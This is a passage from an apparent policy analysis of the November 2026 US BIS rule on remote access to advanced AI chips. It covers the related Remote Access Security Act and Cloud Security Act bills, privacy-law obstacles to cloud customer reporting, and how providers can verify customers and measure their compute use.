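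The main provision, the new section 744.24 of the EAR, is an end-use control, so the need for a licence depends on how the item will be used. BIS requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power "to or for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. BIS will review applications case by case.

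The phrase "to or for" seems to cover a provider that runs jobs for a Chinese company without giving it a login. Access can be direct or indirect, so using a reseller does not avoid the requirement. The rule is aimed at running models as well as training them, while the 2024 proposal required reports only on training.

The "knowledge" test is the usual one in the EAR. BIS expects exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in the listed places owns or controls part of them, even through other companies. This goes further than the licence test. A company run from Singapore with a 30 per cent Chinese investor might not have a Chinese headquarters or parent, but its supplier would still have to look into the investor.

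According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the control covers chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not memory chips supplied on their own. Suppliers also lose the *de minimis* exception, which normally exempts foreign-made products with a small share of American content. A server maker therefore can't avoid the rule by putting American chips in a machine made abroad.

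### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

Computing power is "significant" when its aggregate TPP exceeds 12,000,000, the equivalent of 758 H200s. The server version of Nvidia's H100 has the same peak speed as the H200, which mainly adds memory, so the common estimate of 760 H100s is about right. It takes fewer chips of a newer generation to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H200, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second without the shortcut of skipping zeros, for a TPP of about 36,000.

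| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Servers, at eight chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 575 | 72 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

The November threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is far below the level at which the 2024 proposal would have required a report. In 8-bit arithmetic, it equals 1.5 × 10^18 operations a second. The interim test in President Biden's executive order required a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, about 67 times as many. A cluster at the November threshold, running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, would take more than five years to perform the 10^26 operations that the order also required.

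The November rule therefore applies to many customers who could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time. This fits its aim of covering chips used to run models as well as to train them. But a company that needs 334 B200s for an ordinary chatbot faces the same licence requirement as one that wants 50,000 for training.

### Linked data centres and the customers who count

A provider can't get under the threshold just by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explain that the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a unified whole. A customer with 400 H200s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia has a combined TPP of 12,665,600. That exceeds the threshold if the sites work as one system, but if they are separate, each reaches only about half of it.

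Large cloud companies routinely connect their data centres, so much depends on how closely two sites must work together to count as one. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider using separate machines for customers from the listed countries.

It also matters whether the rule adds different customers' computing power together. Suppose a data centre rents 100 H200s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies. Each company is far below the threshold, but their combined TPP is 15,832,000. BIS describes the test in one place as computing power for "an entity" and in another as computing power for "companies". The data centre needs no licence under the first wording but probably needs one under the second. Morrison Foerster calls the way the rule adds up computing power one of the key issues for public comments.

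### Customers who arrive after the chips

Many data centres buy chips before they know who will rent them. If the licence requirement applied only on the day of shipment, a supplier could ship chips without knowing who the future tenants would be, and the data centre could then rent to anyone.

BIS dealt with this through its rules on in-country transfers. Under the EAR, a new use or user of an item inside a foreign country can count as a transfer even if the item stays in the same rack. If a data centre later starts providing computing power above the threshold to companies from the listed places, BIS requires a licence from "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer", whether or not that party took part in the original sale.

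This keeps the legal connection to the hardware, but in practice it regulates new cloud contracts. A Malaysian data centre with no American owners or employees may therefore need permission from the US government to accept a customer. It is unclear whether the United States can enforce this requirement, but it has some influence over a data centre that wants more American chips.

### The exemption for recommender systems

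The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to decide which products or posts to show people. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Chinese-owned shopping and video apps have customers around the world, so they have an ordinary commercial reason to rent chips outside China.

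But the same chips can do other work. A Chinese retailer that rents 2,000 H200s might rank products during the day and train a language model at night. The cloud provider can see that the chips are busy but usually can't see the program, so it would have to rely on what the customer tells it or negotiate a right to check. Under the rest of section 744.24, a supplier needs to know who owns the customer and how much computing power it gets, but to use the exemption, somebody also has to know what the customer is running.

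### Ninety days for existing services

Data centres that were already providing computing power above the threshold to such companies before 19 November 2026 have until 17 February 2027 (90 days) to obtain a licence to continue. An application still pending on that date isn't enough. Some shipments that were already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance.

A data centre that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This is a threat to cut off its supply of chips, so a company that already has all the chips it wants has less reason to apply than one that plans to expand. Applying could also mean telling the government about deals whose past legality is in dispute.

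The comment period closes on 19 January, 29 days before the deadline. If commenters persuade BIS to change how it adds up computing power, many data centres will already have applied, ended contracts or separated their machines based on the original method.

### What BIS learns from a licence application

Section 744.24 requires a data centre to obtain a licence from BIS before it provides the service. Sending BIS the customer's name is not enough. Officials can therefore refuse a licence before a training run starts, whereas under the 2024 proposal they could have received a report when the run was half finished.

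Still, officials would struggle to decide such an application without knowing who the Chinese customer is, how much computing power it wants and what for, so the applications should give BIS details of individual rentals that it has never had. The 90-day deadline could produce a one-off list of large rentals by Chinese companies abroad, though only of those whose providers think they have a chance of approval.

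BIS gets no such information when a customer stays below the threshold, or when a provider turns a customer away to avoid the paperwork. Providers will still do a lot of checking in these cases, because they must find out who owns a customer before they can know whether they need a licence. But the results stay in company files unless BIS asks for them. The rule could easily lead to thousands of checks and only a few dozen licence applications.

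### Five countries and a monthly report

A separate part of the November rule does require reporting. This requirement goes with the new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS imposed because it thinks the risk of advanced chips being diverted there is too high. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

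This requirement depends on the destination, so the 12,000,000 TPP threshold does not apply. A Malaysian company that wants a few dozen H200s for local hospitals is subject to the requirement even if it has never had a Chinese customer.

BIS waives the licence requirement for US-headquartered companies in exchange for reports, so an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary can receive chips without a licence, while a Malaysian, Japanese or French competitor in Malaysia needs one. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report, meaning whoever sends the chips or passes them on. The American company that receives them reports only if it also does one of these things.

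Gayed writes that the reports are monthly and come under section 743.10 of the EAR. He describes 1 December 2026 both as the start of the first reporting cycle and as the first deadline. The start of the cycle seems more likely, since a deadline on that date would have given exporters only twelve days to prepare.

BIS's summary of the rule does not list what the report must contain. An exporter's own records normally show the buyer, the delivery address, and the model and number of chips. BIS could use these records to build a register of where American companies keep their advanced chips in the five countries. It could then notice if a small company suddenly received enough chips for a very large cluster, or send an inspector to count the machines. These records would not show who logs in, so the exporter would have to ask the cloud company, which might have to ask its resellers.

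The waiver also leaves section 744.24 in force for American companies, because it removes only the licence requirement for the five countries. An American provider in Malaysia can receive its chips with a monthly report instead of a licence, but it still needs a licence to rent 800 H200s to a company with a parent in Beijing.

### The Malaysian rental under the new rules

The Singapore company with a parent in Beijing can now get very different treatment depending on the details of the rental. The chips in each case below are H200s.

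| What happens | Licence | What BIS learns |
|---|---|---|
| An American provider brings 1,000 chips to Malaysia and has no customers from the listed places | None, if the exporter reports | That the provider has received the chips |
| A Malaysian provider does the same | Needed for the shipment | Who is buying the chips |
| The Singapore company rents 700 of the chips and is the only such customer | None for the rental | Nothing about the company |
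| It plans to rent 800, and the supplier knows before shipping | Needed for the shipment | Who the company is and what it wants to rent |
| It signs up for 800 after the chips arrive | Needed before the service starts | The same, if someone applies |
| It rents 800 for a commercial recommender system | None for the rental | Nothing about the company |
| It rents 800 in Virginia | None | Nothing |

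If the company signs up after the chips arrive, several firms could be responsible for the licence. For example, a Singapore leasing company might own the machines, an American provider might control them, and a Japanese reseller might have signed the contract. Each could think one of the others should apply, so they would do well to agree in their contracts who will.

Section 744.24 does not cover the Virginia case because it applies to exports. It restricts supplies to "overseas data centers", and the Virginia chips stay in the United States. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* therefore describes BIS's old position on cloud computing as narrower but not entirely overturned. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H200s in Virginia, more than thirteen times the threshold, and its provider would need no licence under section 744.24. The 2024 proposal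 would at least have required the provider to identify the customer.

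## Legal power to require reports and the privacy laws in the way

To get a report on the Chinese company renting 10,000 H200s in Virginia, American officials would need the legal power to demand it, and the cloud provider would need to be legally free to hand it over. That power comes from export and emergency law, and privacy law is the main obstacle to disclosure. Members of Congress have introduced bills on both problems, but none has become law.

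### What the government can already demand

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers exports, reexports and transfers of items within a foreign country. The act "does not explicitly address remote access", according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), in which Sen. Dave McCormick's office announced a bill to change that.

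ECRA also lets the Commerce Department require the information it needs to carry out export controls. This power covers the questions BIS asks in chip licence applications, but BIS has a much weaker case for using it to require reports on rentals that involve no controlled shipment.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argued in June that BIS had no authority to require a licence when foreign adversaries train models on American chips through the cloud. This was slightly overstated even then. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* cites earlier BIS guidance under which some services connected with China or Macau could need a licence. The guidance relied on the EAR's "catch-all" controls, which restrict support for activities such as those involving weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence.

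President Trump based Executive Order 13984 on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once a president has declared an emergency, this law lets the government require reports under oath about the foreign transactions it covers. Commerce could therefore try to demand a report on foreign cloud customers without new legislation, as it proposed in 2024. But the power lasts only while the president keeps renewing the emergency, and this emergency concerns cyberattacks, which have little to do with renting chips to run an ordinary chatbot.

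### Two versions of the Remote Access Security Act

The House's *Remote Access Security Act*, H.R. 2683, and the Senate's bill of the same name, S. 3519 (2025), would both add "remote access" to the list of things that ECRA lets BIS regulate. BIS could then require licences for remote access and punish violations. The House bill is much broader than the Senate's.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
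| Persons | Any foreign person | Governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia; companies located or headquartered there, or with an ultimate parent there; people under those governments' jurisdiction |
| Items | Anything subject to US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Service | Any network connection | IaaS only |
| Where the user is | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
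| Risk, as determined by Commerce | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| State of mind | Purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent | Not mentioned |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

The Commerce Control List is the EAR's catalogue of sensitive goods, software and technology. It includes advanced AI chips but not most everyday products.

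Both bills could cover the Singapore company with a parent in Beijing if it rented H200s in Virginia. Only the House bill could cover a Japanese company doing the same, or a Chinese student in Boston who logs in to the Virginia cluster. Baker McKenzie notes that the House bill could also apply to software that people use over the internet. The Senate bill applies only to rented infrastructure. In every case, Commerce would first have to make the finding about risk.

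The Senate bill makes that finding harder than the House bill, which would let Commerce act on a prediction. Under the Senate bill, Commerce would have to show that use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk, such as training a model that makes it much easier to build a biological weapon or one that evades human control through deception. A company could argue that nobody has yet done anything dangerous with a new kind of chip.

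The House bill leaves it unclear whose negligence counts, because its definition attaches the state-of-mind wording to the foreign person's access. A provider could negligently give someone access by skipping an identity check, but it is hard to see how a customer could negligently log in to a cluster it has rented. The wording matters mainly for civil penalties, because the bill doesn't change the standard for criminal liability.

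Both bills would leave BIS to decide whether to require licences, reports or nothing at all. They require Commerce to keep Congress informed about planned rules and their economic effects. The Senate bill also requires a public report within a year on how to protect privacy and limit costs for companies seeking licences.

### The votes, and the deadline in January

The House first passed a Remote Access Security Act by voice vote on 9 September 2024. According to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152*, the Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee the next day, and it went no further before that Congress ended.

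The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the current version of the Remote Access Security Act 51–0, and the House debated it on 12 January 2026. Representative Bill Huizenga summarised the case for it as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat, supported the bill partly because Trump had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it.

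Representative Michael Baumgartner, who supported the bill, seems to have described the Senate version to the House. He said it covered "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That phrase and his examples of risky uses match the Senate bill, but the bill before the House covers any foreign person. Members who relied on his description would have thought they were voting for a much narrower bill.

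The bill passed 369–22 that day, according to Wise, an export-control lawyer at Crowell & Moring. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* adds that 39 members did not vote. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed it there in June. Congress.wiki shows no progress on the Senate's own bill since it was introduced on 17 December 2025.

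In June, Representative Mike Lawler, the House sponsor, also offered the text as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the annual defence bill. Members often attach other measures to the defence bill because Congress passes one almost every year. But the House Rules Committee chose to decide which amendments to this bill get a vote, so offering one does not guarantee a vote.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

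### What the bill would add to the November rule

Baumgartner told the House that the bill would, for example, let Commerce require a licence when a Chinese firm wants to rent advanced chips in an overseas data centre. Ten months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed such a requirement for large rentals without the bill, by regulating how data centres use the chips. BIS said the aim was to further align protections for remote access with its controls on physical shipments.

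The rule clearly makes the bill less urgent for the overseas rentals that worried Congress most. But Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, seemed to accept that it left more to do. He called the rule only "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), despite that headline.

The bill would still change a lot for chips in the United States, which the November rule doesn't cover. The bill would also let BIS regulate smaller rentals directly, or require reports from providers that aren't buying chips.

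For overseas rentals, the main benefit would be legal certainty. A data centre could argue that BIS stretches the word "transfer" by applying it to a new cloud contract, and could quote members of Congress who said that existing law did not cover remote access. BIS would answer that it is controlling what people do with exported chips, which ECRA plainly allows. BIS has the better argument when a supplier knows about the Chinese customer before shipping, but its argument is weaker when the customer appears two years later.

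Such a challenge may never reach a judge. ECRA exempts BIS from the ordinary procedure for suing federal agencies over their rules, so a company would probably have to raise a constitutional claim, argue that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers, or break the rule and fight the penalty.

### What the Stored Communications Act forbids

Even if BIS has the power to demand a report, an American provider may break the law by sending it. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects customers of email services and "remote computing services", which offer the public storage or processing over a network. A service that rents out AI chips closely fits that description.

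Under the Stored Communications Act (18 U.S.C. 2702), a provider must not knowingly disclose the content of a customer's communications to anyone. It may share other customer records with private parties but not with a government body in the United States. The act also protects foreigners. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court held that it covered an Indian citizen's emails stored on American servers. Customers can sue over deliberate violations.

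The exceptions that matter most for disclosures to the government are:

- the customer consents;
- the government has a warrant, a court order or, for some information, a subpoena;
- the provider needs to disclose the information to run its service or protect its own rights or property;
- the provider believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury.

None of these exceptions obviously permits a routine report on every large foreign customer. Training a big model is not an emergency, and a customer that pays its bills and follows its contract doesn't threaten the provider's property. A BIS regulation is not a subpoena or a court order. BIS could argue that its regulation carries the authority of ECRA or the emergency powers act, but neither law expressly overrides the Stored Communications Act.

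The government can compel much of the same information one customer at a time. What it needs depends on the information:

| Information in a possible report | Probable category | What the government would normally need |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, means of payment, login times and network addresses | Basic customer record | A subpoena |
| Beneficial owners, and how heavily the customer uses the chips | Other customer record | A court order or warrant |
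| Programs, training data and model weights | Content | A warrant |

The act's list of basic records closely matches the identity details that Commerce wanted providers to collect in 2024. BIS already has subpoena power under ECRA, so it can get most of those details once it suspects a particular customer. A subpoena is much less useful for finding suspicious customers, because officials have to know whom to ask about.

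It is sometimes unclear whether data legally counts as content. Model weights are not a message in the ordinary sense, but a court might well treat them as content because a customer may send them to the provider and store them there. The Stored Communications Act lets the government compel providers to disclose some content without a warrant. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) argues that Congress should require a warrant for all content.

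### Consent, and reports through the exporter

Consent is the simplest way around the ban. A provider that needs a licence to serve a Chinese company can require the company, as a condition of the contract, to let it share the company's details with BIS. A customer that wants the chips will probably agree. Consent works less well for a report meant to expose evasion, because the customers with most to hide can refuse and look for another provider. A sentence buried in standard terms is also less certain to count as consent.

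The structure of the chip rules avoids part of the problem. A cloud provider may give customer records to a private company, such as a chip exporter, and the exporter may pass them to BIS because it isn't the customer's cloud provider. A customer could object that this is a disclosure to the government in two steps, especially if BIS designed the arrangement for that purpose. Still, the provider would be legally safer than if it sent BIS the same records directly.

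### Gottheimer's change from orders to permission

A January 2026 draft bill by Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies*, would have ordered the Commerce Department to make American IaaS providers verify their foreign customers. If a customer was associated with a "specified foreign entity", the provider would have had to send the verification to the intelligence agencies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

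The draft takes its definition of a specified foreign entity from the tax code, which includes companies based in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, and many companies they control. Commerce would also have had to ban any such customer it found using the service for malicious cyber activity.

The draft's duties don't depend on training, on AI chips or on the size of the rental, although its title mentions training AI models. A Chinese shop hosting its website on an American server would have appeared in the same reports as a company renting 10,000 H200s. The draft also has no exception to the Stored Communications Act. Providers could have argued that Congress must have meant to allow a disclosure that it had ordered, but they would have preferred an explicit exception.

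In June, Gottheimer instead offered an amendment to the defence bill that would create exceptions to the Stored Communications Act for reports to Commerce. He and Moolenaar then introduced the Cloud Security Act, H.R. 9546, as a separate bill.

The bill's two sponsors describe it differently. In *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), Gottheimer's office says the bill would let providers "voluntarily report suspected misuse" by customers associated with American adversaries. In the same release, Moolenaar says it will "require" providers to protect their products by verifying their users' identities.

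The official record supports Gottheimer's description. The full title of the *Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes "exceptions for notifications to the United States Government", and the bill would amend the Stored Communications Act's lists of exceptions for content and for customer records. Such exceptions would allow providers to report but would not require them to. The House also sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee, which handles that privacy law, whereas the Foreign Affairs Committee handled the Remote Access Security Act. Moolenaar's description fits the January draft much better.

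Gottheimer's amendment does not seem to have made it into the House's defence bill. The headline of his office's July release, *Gottheimer Champions Six Amendments and Other Key Priorities* (2026), mentions drones, military students, the Gaza–Egypt border and foreign surveillance technology, but not the cloud. This is weak evidence, because a headline isn't a complete list. The separate bill went to committee on 30 June.

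"Extraordinary legal risks" discourage companies from giving customer records to the government, according to *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), from Moolenaar's committee. The bill would reduce those risks, but it would not give providers much reason to look for misuse. A provider that reports misuse could lose a valuable customer and draw attention to its own mistakes. The Commerce Department would learn of some suspicious customers but could not tell how many others providers had missed or ignored.

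The Cloud Security Act could matter more in combination with other rules. If its exceptions cover reports that a regulation requires, they would remove one of the main obstacles to mandatory reporting. The Remote Access Security Act alone would give BIS more power to demand such reports but leave the Stored Communications Act in place.

### Reporting a European customer

If the United States revived the 2024 training report and a start-up in Munich rented a very large cluster from an American provider, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would cover the founders' names, an engineer's email address and many of the network addresses in the login records. It usually wouldn't cover the start-up's name, the number of chips or the dates of the run, because it protects information about identifiable people, not about companies as such.

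The provider would need a legal basis for disclosing that personal data. Under the GDPR, a legal obligation counts as a basis only if it comes from EU or member state law, so an American regulation doesn't qualify. The provider could instead claim a legitimate interest in obeying American law, but would then have to weigh that interest against the rights of the people it reports.

The provider would also need a lawful way to send the data out of the EU. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's order is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, but the provider can still use the regulation's other grounds for transfers. One of these is the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which allows transfers of personal data to American companies that certify they follow its principles. Those principles allow some exceptions where American law requires disclosure.

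The severity of the conflict depends a good deal on which company has the file. An American parent that already holds the data under the framework is in a fairly good position. An Irish subsidiary that transfers the file only because officials in Washington want it is in a much worse position. The maximum GDPR fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Commerce was too optimistic in 2024 when it dismissed commenters' worries about European privacy law.

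The United States has partly dealt with a similar conflict over criminal evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that before 2018 it was disputed whether an American warrant could reach data that a provider stored abroad. Congress settled this by requiring providers to produce data they control, wherever they store it. Under the text in the U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act* (2019), courts also consider foreign law in some cases, but the special procedure for this covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States. Daskal, a national security lawyer, writes that Britain and Australia have agreements in place but talks with the EU have stalled.

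That procedure wouldn't help much with mandatory reports. It lets a provider object in court to a particular demand for a customer's communications. A provider that files a report every time a large training run starts would have no way to object in court unless the reporting law created one.

A reporting rule could avoid much of the conflict with European privacy law by requiring less information. A provider can usually report where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters without naming an individual, but it can't report beneficial owners without naming individuals, because beneficial owners are people by definition.

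China's laws on such disclosures are stricter. Its Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A Shanghai cloud company that gives an American exporter a list of its remote users under the January 2026 rule could argue that the recipient is a private business applying for a licence. Chinese officials might disagree, since they know the list is going to BIS.

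### Reports without suspicion

The main civil-liberties objection to mandatory reporting is that it would give the government information about people who are not suspected of anything. New America's *Skydiving Without a Parachute* (2018) criticised the CLOUD Act for lacking essential protections, even though that law mostly concerns demands in particular investigations. Routine reports on foreign customers would involve less review, because officials would get the information before they had a reason to request it.

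Supporters of mandatory reporting can point to banks, which have reported large cash transactions to the government for decades. The Supreme Court upheld the core of that system in 1974. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand without first giving the hotel a chance to object. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have made Airbnb hand over data on its hosts every month. The hotel and Airbnb rulings help cloud providers because a business has constitutional rights in its own records, even if its foreign customers have few or none. A reporting requirement could still be lawful, but one limited to very large training runs would be much easier to defend than one covering every foreign account.

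Under the Cloud Security Act, a provider that suspected misuse could probably voluntarily give Commerce a customer's files without a warrant, because the Act would amend the privacy-law exceptions for content as well as for records. An employee might become suspicious mainly because a customer has a Chinese name, and the customer might never find out that the files were shared. An exception covering only customer records would meet most of the need usually cited for voluntary reporting, which is to warn the government about real misuse. Officials could then seek a warrant for the content.

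Americans could also have to give providers more information, because a provider must check who its customers are before it knows which ones are foreign. The 2024 proposal's lighter check on self-declared Americans would limit this, but it would also make it easier for foreign customers to falsely claim to be American.

Companies also worry about their own secrets, since a competitor could learn from a report on a training run when a new model is coming. ECRA already restricts public release of information that BIS collects through licences and reports, and both versions of the Remote Access Security Act would extend that protection to remote access. The restriction doesn't stop other agencies from seeing the information. The Senate bill's ten-year limit would at least require Congress to decide later whether to keep the controls.

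## What a cloud provider can verify and measure

Even if Congress removed the legal obstacles, providers could report only what they can find out. They keep good records of how much computing each customer buys. They know less about who ultimately owns the customer, and usually even less about what the customer does with the chips.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how a US scheme for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on AI computing could work. Microsoft had already called for such checks. The scheme would apply only to customers buying about as much computing as it took to train the leading models of the time. The provider would verify the company, its directors and its owners, and ask what the computing was for. It would also report customers that matched a government list of high-risk profiles, such as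 companies with strong ties to a country of concern. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers, partly because a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, while nobody can take back an exported chip.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for providers. Besides keeping records, they would protect AI models from theft, check what customers tell them, and cut off customers who break the rules. Both schemes cover only very large customers, so they are much narrower than the 2024 proposal to check every foreign account.

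### Who the customer is

Even without special checks, a provider normally has a customer's name, billing address, payment details and network addresses, which it needs for billing and fraud prevention. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this information.

| Evidence | What it can show | How a customer can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration papers | That the company exists, and who its directors are | Set up a new company with hired directors |
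| Payment details | Which account the money comes from | Pay through a related company |
| Network addresses | Where the connection appears to come from | Connect through a server in another country |
| Company registers | The immediate shareholders, in some countries | Add a holding company in a country that keeps owners secret |
| The customer's declaration | What the customer is willing to sign | Lie |

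Payment details are fairly good evidence of who a customer is, because a bank has usually checked the account holder already. Egan and Heim expect companies to have their ownership details ready for the same reason. Network addresses are weaker evidence, since a French engineer on a business trip might log in from Shenzhen, and someone in Shenzhen might appear to be in Singapore by connecting through a rented server there.

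Ownership is the hardest thing to verify. In the earlier example, the Japanese reseller could look up the Singapore company's directors and immediate shareholders in a public register. But if the only shareholder is a holding company in a country that doesn't publish ownership, the reseller can't trace ownership any further through public records. Singapore also requires companies to report who controls them, but only public agencies can see that information.

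A founder in Beijing could also have five associates each hold 20 per cent of the shares on the founder's behalf. None would reach the 25 per cent at which the 2024 proposal counts a shareholder as a beneficial owner. The founder would still count as having "substantial control", but that control may rest on a private contract that is not listed in any register.

Banks have struggled with the same problem for decades. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022, according to figures that Egan and Heim cite, yet criminals still used shell companies to hide from banks. The Treasury responded with a rule that would have made most US companies report who controls them from January 2024. In March 2025 it exempted companies formed in the United States, so the register does little to help identify who controls a Delaware shell company.

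A provider also needs to know the whole ownership chain to identify the ultimate parent under the November 2026 rule. Even then, a company's headquarters can be hard to identify if its registered office is in Singapore and its executives are in Shenzhen.

Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for risky customers, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on those customers' owners. This seems realistic for customers renting thousands of chips, because they are few and each pays enough to justify the work. These checks would make a false identity more expensive to maintain, but a state-backed company could probably afford one.

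### How much computing a customer could have done

A provider can estimate the quantity of computing from its own bills:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The invoice lists the number of chips and the rental time, and Heim and colleagues consider these records very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. The chip's data sheet gives its peak speed. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips achieve, and it is well below 100 per cent because they spend time waiting for data and for each other.

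Take 760 H100s, just above the threshold in the November 2026 rule. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster performs:

760 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations a second

That comes to about 9.5 × 10^24 operations a year. The cluster would need about ten and a half years to reach 10^26 operations, the interim threshold for the 2024 training report. With 8-bit numbers, the chips work twice as fast, so the cluster would need half the time.

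The provider can't tell the utilisation or the number format from its bills. If utilisation could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent and the customer could be using either format, the highest estimate for a rental is six times the lowest. But the provider can calculate an upper limit by assuming 8-bit numbers and 100 per cent utilisation. At that limit, 760 H100s would take more than two years to reach 10^26 operations. A provider that rented them out for one year can therefore rule out a run of that size on its own machines without examining anything the customer did.

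These estimates are easy to get wrong. Heim and colleagues write that reaching 10^26 operations takes about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. With 16-bit numbers, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, so about 38,000 would be enough. A regulator that relied on the 60,000 figure would miss some customers who could reach the threshold.

A provider can narrow the range by measuring how busy the chips are. It can read counters on the chips or, less precisely, use power consumption and memory traffic. The result still combines all of the customer's models, so it doesn't show whether the customer used the chips for one large training run, twenty small ones or a chatbot.

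The provider can also compare the total with what the customer says it did. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, it learns from. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 37 days on 5,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. If a customer reports that training run but rented the chips for six months, the run accounts for only a fifth of the time. The customer may have left the chips idle or run experiments that failed, but the provider would have a good reason to ask.

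### Capacity and total operations

A capacity threshold depends on how fast a customer's chips could work at one moment, while an operations threshold depends on how much work they do over time. The table compares four rentals of H100s by a company with a parent company in Beijing, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation.

| Rental | Above the November capacity threshold? | Operations | Above 10^26? |
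|---|---|---|---|
| 800 chips for a year, to run a chatbot | Yes | 1.0 × 10^25 | No |
| 40,000 chips for 90 days | Yes | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 10,000 chips from each of four providers for 90 days | Yes, at each | 3.1 × 10^25 at each | Only in total |
| 700 chips from each of ten providers for 14 months | No | 1.0 × 10^25 at each | Only in total |

The data centre's operator or another supplier needs a licence to serve the chatbot company, even though that company is not close to doing a frontier training run. The company with ten providers could train a model using more than 10^26 operations without any provider exceeding the capacity threshold, though coordinating the training across ten sites would be difficult.

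A capacity threshold is easier to apply than an operations threshold. The provider knows how many chips a contract includes before the customer switches them on, but it has to keep a running total of operations for as long as the rental lasts. However, an operations threshold is closer to what policymakers worry about, which is usually powerful models rather than large numbers of chips.

### Training, fine-tuning or running a model

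Whether a customer is training a model matters for a training report, but much less for a licence under the November rule.

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions; a backward pass, which calculates how to improve them and takes about twice as much computing; and an update to the model's weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. In a large training run, thousands of chips go through these steps together. Their power use rises while they calculate and falls while they exchange results, roughly once a second. They send each other a lot of data but exchange little with the internet. Chips running a chatbot have a more irregular pattern because requests arrive from outside at random times.

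A provider can measure much about how a customer uses its chips without reading the customer's program or data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that providers often already collect such measurements to improve their services. But some popular ways of telling training from inference are unreliable. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn against assuming that training needs more precise numbers than inference, because developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers.

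The best evidence available to Heim and colleagues came from classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories. One identified, with 95 per cent accuracy, which of ten kinds of AI model a chip was working on. Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would carry over to commercial clouds, and thought a 5 per cent error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since tested the more relevant distinction, between training and other work, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to the B200. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and mislabelled 3.06 per cent of the other work as training.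 On undisguised work, it was more than 99 per cent accurate even for chip models missing from its training data.

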